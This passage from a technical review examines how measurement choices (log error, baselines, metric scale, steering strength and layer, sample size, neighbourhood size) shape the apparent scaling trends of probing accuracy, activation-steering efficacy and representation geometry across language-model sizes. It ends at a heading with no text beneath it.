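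Converting accuracy to log error magnifies the sampling noise in near-perfect scores. On 200 items, an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.028, and an accuracy of 0.99 has one of 0.007. In log error, the standard errors are 0.14 and 0.70, so the near-perfect score becomes the less precise one. The standard error of a small log error is roughly one over the square root of the number of mistakes, so a precision of 10% requires about 100 mistakes, or 10,000 test items at an error of 1%. Wu and Wei's 36,000 items are enough for this, but many probe studies use a few hundred. An ordinary least-squares fit to the logarithms gives these studies' noisiest points, usually the largest models, as much weight as any other.

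### The effect of an assumed irreducible error

Subtracting a constant from the errors before taking logarithms changes the exponent, sometimes by a lot. Each curve in the table passes through the two errors that the size law gives at 7 and 72 billion parameters, but with a different assumed irreducible error. The last two columns extend each curve to a smaller and a larger model.

| Assumed irreducible error | Exponent between 7 and 72 billion | Error at 0.5 billion | Error at 720 billion |
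|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.175 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.182 | 0.037 |
| 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.210 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.385 | 0.052 |

All four curves fit the two points exactly. Assuming a constant of 0.03 raises the exponent from 0.22 to 0.37, and assuming 0.05 raises it to more than three times 0.22. The forecasts at ten times the size vary much less, ranging from 0.035 to 0.052.

A wider range of model sizes narrows the choice of constant. Wu and Wei measured an error of 0.18 on their smallest model, which fits a constant of 0 or 0.01 but not one of 0.03 or more. Small constants are harder to exclude, because although their own fits put the irreducible error at or near zero on all six tasks, two of the 90% intervals are wide. The interval for the content-policy task reaches 0.023, about a third of the fitted error on the 72-billion-parameter model. The interval for harmful requests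 hidden in an agent's data reaches 0.033, which is 80% of the fitted error on the same model. The data for that second task fit both a curve that keeps falling towards zero and one that has almost levelled off.

### Character information in 16 models

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) ran into most of these problems and recorded how each correction changed their conclusions. They probed 16 models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for facts about the spelling of English words. Language models process tokens instead of letters, so they have to learn spelling indirectly. The eleven tasks had about 800 examples each and included naming a word's last letter, its most frequent letter and the letter at a given position.

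For each example, they compared a prompt that posed the question, such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is", with a neutral sentence that mentioned the word but posed no question. They trained a probe on the activations at the final token of each prompt, where the model would give its answer. They also probed the word's own tokens in the neutral sentence to find out what a model encodes about a word before a question is posed. No word appeared in both the training and test data of a probe.

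That last precaution came out of a pilot with about 100 words. When the same words could appear in both training and testing, the probe for the most frequent letter scored a perfect 1.000 on Qwen3-8B. With separate words, the probe scored 0.358 on the same model, barely above the 0.309 from always giving the most common answer, because too few words were left to train on. With 6,000 words to draw from, the score was 0.845.

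The choice of baseline changed the results just as much. When the prompt included three worked examples, the last-letter probe was right about 94% of the time with the question and 55% with the neutral sentence, averaged over the models. Always guessing the most common last letter is right 14.5% of the time, and measured from that baseline, the neutral sentence kept half of the signal (0.503). But a predictor that sees only the word's length and its set of letters is also right 55% of the time, and measured from that baseline, the neutral sentence kept none of the signal (−0.009). The apparent signal at the neutral sentence's final token was information that any description of the word contains. The word's own tokens still scored 0.30 above this second baseline, so the models did encode the last letter there.

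A baseline of this kind does not necessarily change a scaling exponent. If b is the baseline accuracy, the usual correction rescales an accuracy a to (a − b)/(1 − b), so the corrected error is (1 − a)/(1 − b). This divides every error by the same number, which shifts a line on log-log axes without changing its slope. A baseline can change the slope when the fit uses the logit or a ratio like the retained signal above.

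The probes failed against the word-only baseline on two counting tasks. Acharya and colleagues had balanced their examples by the correct count, which made long words more likely to have high counts. The probe for how often a letter occurs beat the baseline in only 2 of the 16 models. Matching word lengths did not solve the problem, because the letter in question and the number of repeated letters also predicted the answer. After the team removed those cues too, the probe beat the baseline in 14 models. On the corrected task, the effect of asking the question did not grow significantly with model size.

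Part of the signal did grow with size. On four tasks with no worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy advantage of the question over the neutral sentence rose by 0.09 to 0.19 per tenfold increase in parameters. The growth was about as large in the second half of each model's layers, but always within 0.014 of zero in the first quarter. Accuracy at the word's own tokens did not grow reliably either. Taking the best layer of each model therefore risks mixing an early signal that is similar at every size with a late one that grows. These slopes are in raw accuracy, and the last-letter probe reached about 98% on the largest model, so the ceiling probably makes the growth look smaller than it is.

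The ceiling had the opposite effect on another result. Acharya and colleagues measured the gap between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. Researchers often take such a gap as evidence that a model has information it doesn't express. For last letters, the gap averaged 0.424 in the three smallest models and 0.013 in the three largest, and its correlation with log model size was −0.81. On the logit scale, the correlation was only −0.31 (p = 0.24). They had decided in advance that they would claim the gap narrows with size only if the logit correlation was significant and at least 0.4 in magnitude, so they dropped the claim.

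An invented example shows how much the narrowing of a gap can depend on the scale. At a small model size, the probe scores 0.90 and the model 0.48. At a large size, they score 0.995 and 0.98. The raw gap shrinks from 0.42 to 0.015, a factor of 28. The logit gap shrinks only from 2.28 to 1.40, a factor of 1.6, because the large model still makes four times as many mistakes as the probe. Once a probe is close to perfect, the raw gap is little more than the model's error, so it narrows mostly because larger models answer more accurately.

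The logit result is noisy because the last-letter probe made so few mistakes on the largest models. It scored 0.99 to 1.00 on them, which means at most about eight mistakes in 800. In the example above, the probe's 0.995 would correspond to four mistakes, and two more or two fewer would move the logit gap from 1.40 to 0.99 or 2.10. The weaker correlation may therefore partly reflect noise among the largest models. It was a good reason to drop the claim that the gap narrows, but a p-value of 0.24 from 16 models does not show that the gap is constant.

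The other tasks showed no common trend. The gap narrowed for word length on both scales, grew for identifying which letter comes before another, and stayed near zero for identifying the letter at a given position. After correction for the 21 correlations tested, only the raw trend for last letters remained significant, and the ceiling distorts that trend. The comparison also favours the probe, which is trained on hundreds of labelled examples while the model gets three.

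### Whether abrupt trends come from the metric

A ceiling can make a steady trend look as if it is ending, and other metrics can make one look as if it starts suddenly. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of these sudden starts are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models cannot predict it. In response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

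Their argument starts from the probability that a model gets each token right. Suppose that the error per token halves each time model size grows by a fixed factor, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and that a ten-token answer counts only if every token is correct. The share of correct answers is then the per-token accuracy to the tenth power, or 0.6%, 11%, 35% and 60%. The error per token follows a power law, but the ability seems almost absent in the smallest model and common in the largest. A metric that gives credit for each correct token would show steady progress.

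A pass mark has the same effect in a more extreme form. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a score rises with the logarithm of scale, but the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a threshold, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size. The success rate of the grammaticality probes described earlier can jump this way too.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep S-curve can look like a break. With more models, four tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent followed smooth S-curves. Finding such a curve afterward is easier than forecasting it, however, because a steep S-curve is nearly flat before it rises, which makes it hard to predict from small models where the rise will come.

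Measuring the flat part of the curve on a transformed scale requires many test items. In the ten-token example, the smallest model gets 0.6% of answers right, so on 200 questions it has a 30% chance of getting none right. The logarithm of a zero score is undefined, and with so few correct answers, the difference between one and two looks like a doubling of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends larger test sets and many more samples per question for this reason. It also cautions that picking a smoother metric after seeing a jump may be hindsight bias, because users often care about the original metric, and a forecast of the smoother metric may not predict the original one.

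Some jumps remain on continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice benchmarks. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score, a squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. The results are plotted against loss, not model size, so they concern how an ability depends on general language skill. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, including vocabulary statistics, and takes this as evidence of a real reorganisation.

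In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained small models from hundreds of random seeds at each of several sizes and tested whether the models could add numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, successful and unsuccessful. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Plotting one seed at each size could produce either a smooth curve or a sudden break.

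The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. They found a similar split in Qwen2.5 after resetting the last attention layer and the output layer and training further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 10% questions in the mix, some of the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero and the others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model at least matched guessing. The smaller model's loss on the correct answers also had two peaks across runs. The split mostly separates runs that relearned the answer format from runs that did not. Resetting two layers is also a much smaller change than pretraining from scratch with a new seed.

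The finding still matters for probe curves, because organisations usually release one model per size. Wu and Wei's three seeds varied the labels and the probe's training, but not the underlying model. A step or dip between two neighbouring sizes could therefore come from random variation in a single pretraining run, and changing the metric's scale would not reveal that.

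## Steering efficacy against model size

Published studies disagree about whether larger models are harder to steer. Some report that steering weakens with size, others that it strengthens or stays about the same, and one found that steering had almost no effect at any size. Steering involves more choices than probing, because researchers must decide how far to push the activations, at which layers, and how much damage to the text to accept. Any of these choices can create or hide a trend with model size.

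### Units and headroom

On multiple-choice questions, researchers measure efficacy as the change in how often the model picks the target answer, or in that answer's probability or logit. For longer responses, they usually have another language model rate how strongly each response shows the behaviour. Frequencies and probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the measured effect depends on their values before steering. The table shows the effect of steering that shifts the logit by 1 in either direction.

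| Starting probability | Change after a logit shift of +1 | Change after a logit shift of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.231 | −0.231 |
| 0.80 | +0.116 | −0.205 |
| 0.95 | +0.031 | −0.075 |

Headroom is the distance between a model's unsteered score and the top of the scale. Suppose a small model gives the target answer a probability of 0.50 and a large one gives it 0.95. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of that answer in both models, the probability rises about seven times less in the large model, so steering looks weaker there. Steering the large model away from the answer by the same amount also changes the probability more than twice as much as steering towards it, so steering away looks more effective.

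Explaining a weak steering result by limited headroom requires checking the starting probability. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives this explanation for why steering towards the word "she" raised its probability by only 0.012. But the word started at about 0.4, where a logit shift of 1 would add 0.24, so its probability had plenty of room to rise. The paper also lists 0.151 as the largest effect for what appears to be the same concept.

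An average effect can also hide opposite responses to steering. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that steering shifts the model away from the intended behaviour on some inputs, even for behaviours that steer well on average. A smaller average effect on a large model could therefore mean that steering has a weaker effect on every input or that it has the opposite effect on more of them.

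### Strength, layer and coherence

If the typical activation has length 50 in a small model and 200 in a large one, a steering vector of length 10 is 20% of the activation length in the small model and 5% in the large one. Scaling every steering vector to length 1 does not fix this, because the activations still differ in length.

Even a relative length may not suit every model, because efficacy does not keep rising with strength. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours became more pronounced up to a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. The best strength varied between behaviours, and for a vegan persona it was higher when they computed the vector from more examples.

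With a curve of this shape, testing every model at the same strength can produce a trend in either direction. Suppose efficacy is 0.4(s/s₀)e^(1 − s/s₀), where s is the strength, so that it peaks at 0.4 when s = s₀. Let s₀ be 4 in a small model and 8 in a large one. At strength 4, the small model scores 0.40 and the large one 0.33. At strength 8, the small model scores 0.29 and the large one 0.40. If the strength were tuned for each model, both would score 0.40, showing that they are equally steerable.

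The layer matters at least as much. Billa steered Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, on five kinds of factual prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of". Steering at the middle layer raised the probability of the target answer by at most 0.006, while steering at the best layer for each kind of prompt raised it by 0.08 to 0.35. These best layers were all close to the end of the model, but for refusal in Llama 2, the best layers are about 40% of the way through. Comparing models at a fixed layer may therefore test one model at a good layer and another at a poor one.

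Strong steering can also make a model repeat itself or ignore the question. Some studies therefore multiply the rating for the behaviour by a rating for coherence. A response rated 0.9 for behaviour and 0.3 for coherence then scores 0.27, while one rated 0.5 for behaviour and 0.9 for coherence scores 0.45. The combined measure is closer to what a user wants, but a lower score on a large model could reflect either weaker behaviour or less coherent writing.

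### Evidence that larger models are harder to steer

The best-known claim that steering weakens with size comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They applied contrastive activation addition to the Llama 2 chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their multiple-choice questions paired a refusal of a harmful request with an answer that complied. They added the vector at one layer at a time, tried every layer, and kept the largest effect for each model. Then they fitted

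y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x),

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion.

A formula with three constants can pass through three falling values like these whatever the true law is, so the exponential's fit is not evidence that the true law is exponential. A power law plus a constant, with an exponent of about 4.1, passes through the same three values. The two curves differ by less than 0.001 at 30 billion parameters, but at 3 billion the exponential gives 0.76 and the power law gives 4.07.

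The paper describes y both as a percentage change and as a change in probability. A change in probability cannot exceed 1, but the exponential fit exceeds 1 below about 2.3 billion parameters and the power law does below about 4.3 billion. A change relative to the model's usual refusal rate can exceed 1, but then y depends heavily on that rate. Under either reading, the curve is unreliable for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. For larger models, it predicts almost no further change, because the exponential term halves every 1.65 billion parameters and is close to zero by 13 billion.

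The claim therefore rests mostly on the higher value at 7 billion parameters. Ali and colleagues suggest that the vector has less effect in a larger model because the model does more computation after the layer where they add it. But they searched over layers and not strengths, and they list stronger vectors and steering at several layers as next steps. The result would be the same if the 70-billion-parameter model needed a stronger vector.

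A ceiling on refusal could also contribute. In all three models, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it, which Ali and colleagues attribute to safety training that had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. If the larger chat models refused more often to begin with, they had less room to increase, so steering towards refusal would look weaker on them. Differences in the three models' training could matter as well.

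Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) also got better results from a smaller model in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. To generate training examples for safety classifiers, they steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards four bad behaviours: unfaithfulness to a source text, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. They used four methods of computing the steering vector and ten steering strengths. They rated each response for the behaviour, coherence and variety of wording, and combined the ratings in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. The 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and the 32-billion-parameter model in 2. The smaller model also had a higher average rating for the behaviour alone.

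They also report that the combined score correlates negatively with model size in 14 of the 16 combinations. With only two sizes, such a correlation shows only which model scored higher, not the shape of a trend. They acknowledge that their finding applies only to this pair of models.

The comparison pools all ten strengths, from 0.1 to 1, so it does not show how the models compare at their best settings. The same strength may also amount to more steering in one model than in another. Deshpande and colleagues steered every layer, so the 32-billion-parameter model, with 64 layers, received twice as many additions as the 7-billion-parameter model, with 32. The range was also weak for some methods. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between strength and hallucination was 0.77 for ordinary vectors but only 0.14 for vectors scaled to length 1. When they steered a single layer with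 scaled vectors, they used strengths of 7 to 19.

### Evidence that larger models steer as well or better

Billa tested five Pythia models on 23 concepts, each with two possible answers, such as "metal" and "wood". For each concept, Billa computed a steering vector from the difference between average activations and measured how much it raised the probability of the target answer. Billa also applied the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations directly into the model's output step to see which token it would predict. The table gives averages over the concepts, using the best layer for each.

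| Model size (billions) | Logit-lens accuracy | Concepts with accuracy above 0.1 | Increase in target probability from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.055 | 5 | 0.011 |
| 0.41 | 0.075 | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 | 0.111 | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 | 0.118 | 9 | 0.037 |

Billa calls a concept steerable if its logit-lens accuracy exceeds 0.1, so the rise from 5 to 9 steerable concepts is a rise in readability, not in measured steering. Logit-lens accuracy predicts which concepts steer well within each of the two largest Pythia models, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but the correlation is only 0.42 in the smallest. The number of steerable concepts also depends on the 0.1 threshold and stops rising at 2.8 billion parameters.

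The steering effect is 3.4 times as large in the largest model as in the smallest, but it is strongest in the 410-million-parameter model. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of steering effect and model size has a slope of 0.23 and accounts for 45% of the variance. Without the smallest model, the slope drops to 0.03, which is practically no trend. Logit-lens accuracy follows a power law much more closely, with a slope of 0.20 that accounts for 96% of the variance, although it flattens between the two largest models.

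The steering method can affect whether efficacy rises or falls with model size. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using nine goals that included anger, praise and writing in French. They scored short continuations of "I think" by multiplying ratings for behaviour and coherence.

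| Method | Average score, 2 billion | Average score, 9 billion | Goals with a higher score at 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.220 | 0.273 | 9 of 9 |
| Direction of one autoencoder latent | 0.140 | 0.227 | 8 of 9 |
| Vector optimised to activate one latent | 0.365 | 0.347 | 3 of 9 |
| Vector optimised to activate many latents | 0.470 | 0.398 | 2 of 9 |

Contrastive activation addition, which weakened with size in Llama 2, worked better on the larger Gemma model for every goal. Both optimised methods did worse on the larger model on average. They depend on a sparse autoencoder, which had 16,384 latents for both models and may have described the larger one less completely. That alone cannot explain why some methods improved and others did worse, because the single-latent method uses the same autoencoder and improved. Soo and colleagues also steered layer 12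 in both models, which is 46% of the way through the smaller one and 29% of the way through the larger one. The best depth could differ between methods, and using a fixed layer could hurt some methods more than others.

*Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests more model sizes, using the older, original LLaMA series. The paper's method steers the models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It trains several probes on individual attention heads and steers more strongly when the current activation has a lower truthfulness score on a probe. The prompts for all models also included worked examples. The combined score in the last column also reflects whether an answer is informative.

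| Model size (billions) | Truthful answers, before and after steering | Gain in points | Gain in logits | Gain in the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43.2% to 54.2% | 11.0 | 0.44 | 7.1 |
| 13 | 51.3% to 67.0% | 15.7 | 0.66 | 2.6 |
| 33 | 52.0% to 65.2% | 13.2 | 0.55 | 6.8 |
| 65 | 58.1% to 72.3% | 14.2 | 0.63 | 1.6 |

Steering raised truthfulness on the largest model by at least as much as on the smallest. The differences between the three larger models could easily be due to chance, since each percentage has a standard error of about 1.7 points. All four models start near 50%, so differences in headroom matter little and the gains follow the same pattern when measured in logits.

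By contrast, the gain in the combined score shrinks with model size, from 7.1 points on the smallest model to 1.6 on the largest, with a reversal at 33 billion parameters. Steering made the large models more truthful partly at the expense of informative answers. The 65-billion-parameter model's combined score was 84% of its truthfulness score before steering and 70% after. Without worked examples in the prompt, the larger models gave more answers like "I have no comments", and Wang and colleagues report that steering then did not scale beyond 7 billion parameters. Steering therefore appears to hold up well with size when only truthfulness is measured, but less well when informativeness also counts.

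### Readable directions that do not steer

A probe only needs a direction along which the activations differ, but steering also requires later layers to respond when the activations are shifted along that direction. The lower probe errors that Wu and Wei found in larger models therefore don't necessarily mean that larger models are easier to steer.

In Billa's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe classified the factual prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. With 2,304 dimensions, a probe can find some way to separate the classes even when the model's output does not depend on that separation.

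*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) is the broadest test of this gap across model sizes. It covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model from the first of these points onwards. Xun then added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction and compared its effect with that of random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was no larger than random variation would explain. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48. In four of the five exceptions found, all early in training, the vector pushed the answer the wrong way.

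It is unclear from the data whether the lag between being readable and being steerable shrinks with model size. Xun claims no scaling law but concludes that the lag does not shrink. However, the 95% interval for the change with log size runs from −0.72 to 0.44, which allows a trend in either direction. Small effects are also harder to detect in the large models, because the typical effect of a random direction was 0.033 at 12 billion parameters and 0.004 at 160 million. The largest effect of the probe's direction anywhere in the study was 0.016.

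The steering vector's fixed length of 1 is another difficulty. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 early in training to 2.16 at the end, so the same vector was 26 times the typical size at first and less than half of it by the end. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, which is evidence against the explanation that the steering was simply too weak.

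Billa and Xun both steered Pythia models, but Billa found a small average effect and Xun found almost none. Xun steered along a probe's weights, while Billa used the difference between average activations without rescaling it. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa measured lengths from 2 to 149 for these differences. Billa also searched for the layer where steering worked best. A null result for one direction at one place in the model does not mean that the concept cannot be steered.

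Stronger steering does not always help, though. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates paper gains and losses from those already settled, because people take different risks in these two situations. The direction separated new prompts of both kinds, but steering along it at strengths from 50 to 150 left the median bet unchanged. The average bet, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs. It also rose by 12 francs when they steered the opposite way, so the small increases are not evidence that the direction controls betting.

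At each steering strength, about a quarter of the 648 prompts were excluded because they lacked a usable answer with steering, without it, or both. If larger models follow the requested format more reliably under steering, a comparison across sizes would include different prompts for each model.

Bas and Novak's results suggest that even the separation between the two sets of examples used to build a vector poorly predicts how well the vector steers. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and steering performance was −0.05. A falling probe error therefore cannot replace a measurement of steering.

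### Whether the models or the definitions conflict

Differences in definition and method are enough to produce the disagreement, since the same models can show opposite trends. Soo and colleagues found that steering efficacy rose or fell with size across the same two Gemma models, depending on the method. On the four LLaMA models, Wang and colleagues found that the gain from steering persisted in larger models when they counted truthful answers, but mostly shrank with size when they also required the answers to be informative. On Pythia, the result depended on the direction and length of the steering vector and where it was applied.

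The trend with size may also differ between model families. Contrastive activation addition weakened with size in Llama 2 and strengthened in Gemma-2, but those experiments also differed in the behaviour, the layers and the scoring. None of these studies tuned layer and strength separately for every size in several families and then applied one measure to all of them, so the effect of the model family cannot be separated from the effect of the method.

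None of these results supports a power law for steering efficacy. The three Llama 2 values are far from a straight line on log-log axes: the slope is −1.33 between 7 and 13 billion parameters and −0.07 between 13 and 70 billion. The Pythia effects rise with model size only if the smallest model is included. On LLaMA, a power law fitted to the gains in truthfulness accounts for about 20% of their variance. The OLMo and Gemma studies have two sizes each, which is too few to test a power law. The smoothest series, Billa's logit-lens accuracy, measures how readable a concept is rather than how well steering works.

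A change in probability cannot exceed 1, so it could not follow a rising power law indefinitely. The steering strength needed to produce a fixed effect, relative to the size of the activations, would be more suitable to fit because it has no upper limit. Measuring it would require researchers to vary the strength on every model.

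## Geometric statistics against model size

Geometric statistics avoid some of the choices that make steering results hard to compare. But several of them rise with width, the number of dimensions in the activation vectors, even if the shape of the cloud of activations stays the same. Larger models are usually wider, so a trend against model size is informative only if it differs from the trend that width alone would produce.

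### Four statistics and their limits

Take n activation vectors of width d and subtract their average. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along these directions, which together form the spectrum. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

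If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is k. Three directions with variances 8, 1 and 1 have a ratio of 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance.

RankMe is a form of effective rank. It uses the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and

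RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The same three directions give a RankMe of 2.6, because taking square roots narrows the gap between large and small variances. Some researchers apply the formula to the variances themselves, which gives 1.9. This report calls that version the entropy rank.

All three numbers are at least 1 and cannot exceed the number of directions in which the sample varies. That count is at most d and, after centring, at most n − 1. With 500 texts, none of the three can exceed 499, however wide the model is.

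Intrinsic dimension allows for curvature, so a rolled-up sheet of paper has intrinsic dimension two: it varies in three directions, but two coordinates locate any point on it. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate this number from distances between points. One widely used method, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In m dimensions, the share of points whose ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−m). As *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) explains, plotting the negative logarithm of that share against ln μ should therefore give a straight line through the origin with slope m. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty.

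Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, used an older method that takes K neighbours. If T₁, …, T_K are the distances from a point to its K nearest neighbours, the estimate at that point is

m = (K − 1) / [ln(T_K/T₁) + … + ln(T_K/T_(K−1))].

The estimated intrinsic dimension at a point can exceed d, even though the true dimension cannot. For example, with K = 2 and neighbours at distances 1.00 and 1.01, the formula gives about 100, even in a model of width 50.

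Anisotropy is often measured as the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of activation vectors. It is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and for n vectors it cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is close to zero when n is large. The vectors are usually not centred first, so the mean cosine mainly reflects how far the cloud of vectors lies from the origin. If each vector is the sum of a common vector and an independent random deviation, an anisotropy of 0.9 means that the common vector accounts for about 90% of the squared length.

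*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses "anisotropy" to mean the first principal component's share of the variance after centring, rather than the mean cosine. This share lies between 1/d and 1 and measures how elongated the point cloud is. A round cloud far from the origin has a high mean cosine but a low first-component share, so results for the two kinds of anisotropy are not interchangeable.

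### Growth that comes from width alone

Suppose the variances in every model follow λᵢ = 1/i, so the second direction has half the variance of the first, the third has one third, and so on. A wider model only adds more small variances at the end of the list. With enough samples to measure the whole spectrum, the statistics are as follows.

| Width | Participation ratio | Entropy rank | RankMe | First component's share of variance |
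|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 | 47 | 107 | 18% |
| 1,024 | 34 | 182 | 805 | 13% |
| 8,192 | 56 | 657 | 6,220 | 10% |

The participation ratio does not follow a power law in the width d. For large widths it grows roughly as the square of ln d, and its slope on log-log axes falls from 0.31 between widths 128 and 1,024 to 0.23 between 1,024 and 8,192. This is hard to detect over a short range of widths. A straight line fitted to the logarithms at widths 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 has a slope of 0.31 and accounts for 99.8% of the variance, but it predicts a participation ratio of 66 at width 8,192 instead of 56.

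RankMe's log-log slope against width is 0.97 and then 0.98, so it is almost proportional to width. Across the 147-fold range of model sizes N in Qwen2.5, width increases 9.1-fold, or roughly as N^0.44. With this spectrum, RankMe would therefore grow roughly as N^0.43 across the family. A researcher could fit a good power law to that growth without learning anything about how larger models organise information.

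If the variances instead fall as i^(−a) with a between 1/2 and 1, the participation ratio approaches a true power law in width with exponent 2 − 2a. If a is above 1, the ratio levels off, and at a = 2 it is about 2.5 at every width in the table. A plateau can therefore come from a steep spectrum whose shape doesn't change with width.

Dividing by the width d doesn't remove the problem, because it only subtracts 1 from the exponent. A rank that grows as d^0.3 becomes a share that shrinks as d^(−0.7). In the example, the participation ratio triples while its share of the width falls from 14% to 0.7%, so someone could describe the same models as using more dimensions or as using a smaller part of their space.

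### Sample size

Too few samples lower the participation ratio, and they do so most in the models where it is highest. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximation that, when every entry of the activation vector is available, reduces to

1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/true value.

It assumes that the vectors have similar lengths and that both n and the true value are large. The table applies it to two invented models with true participation ratios of 100 and 400. If the second has ten times as many parameters, the true exponent is 0.60.

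| Samples | Estimate for the smaller model | Estimate for the larger model | Exponent in model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 | 133 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 286 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 385 | 0.59 |

With 200 samples, the fitted exponent is half its true value. At still larger model sizes, the estimated statistic would approach 200 and the trend would seem to saturate.

Chun and colleagues also proposed an estimator that corrects most of this bias. The ordinary formula averages products of activations, including products in which the same text appears twice, which theirs omits. They tested it on a Llama 3 model of width 4,096, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low but still showed roughly how dimension rises and falls through the layers. Comparisons between layers of one model may therefore still be usable when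 the sample is small enough to distort a scaling exponent.

### Neighbourhood size and the choice of texts

Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension depend on the distance to the neighbours. In Yu and colleagues' vision models, the estimate fell steadily as the number of neighbours, K, grew. Noise matters most at short distances because it spreads nearby points in every direction. This caused TwoNN to greatly overestimate the dimension in a simulation by Chun and colleagues where the true dimension was known.

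The make-up of the texts can reverse a result. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, measured activations at the last word of text samples from Wikipedia. In Qwen3-8B, samples ending in nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than samples ending in prepositions when the noun samples had over 2,600 different final words and the preposition samples had about 43. When the team gave both groups 25 final words with 400 samples each, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

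Their explanation is that activations for the same word form a cluster. With 10,000 samples spread evenly over 100 words, each point has 99 others that share its word. An estimate from its 50 nearest neighbours can stay inside the cluster and describe how context changes the activations for a single word. An estimate from 100 neighbours must include at least one different word, so it begins to describe how the vocabulary is arranged. In general, this change begins when the number of different words reaches the sample size divided by the number of neighbours.

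The switch came at the predicted point in four Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. This supports comparing model sizes, as long as every model gets the same texts and the same number of neighbours. But near the switch, the dimension estimate also depends on how tightly each model clusters its words. Osman and colleagues found that this clustering weakens in late layers, where they also saw a second peak in dimension that they consider an artefact.

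In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) use theory and experiments to argue that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. If so, an estimate that falls with model size may still reflect a real difference between the models, but that difference is not necessarily a fall in dimension.

### Rank rises while the share of the first component stays level

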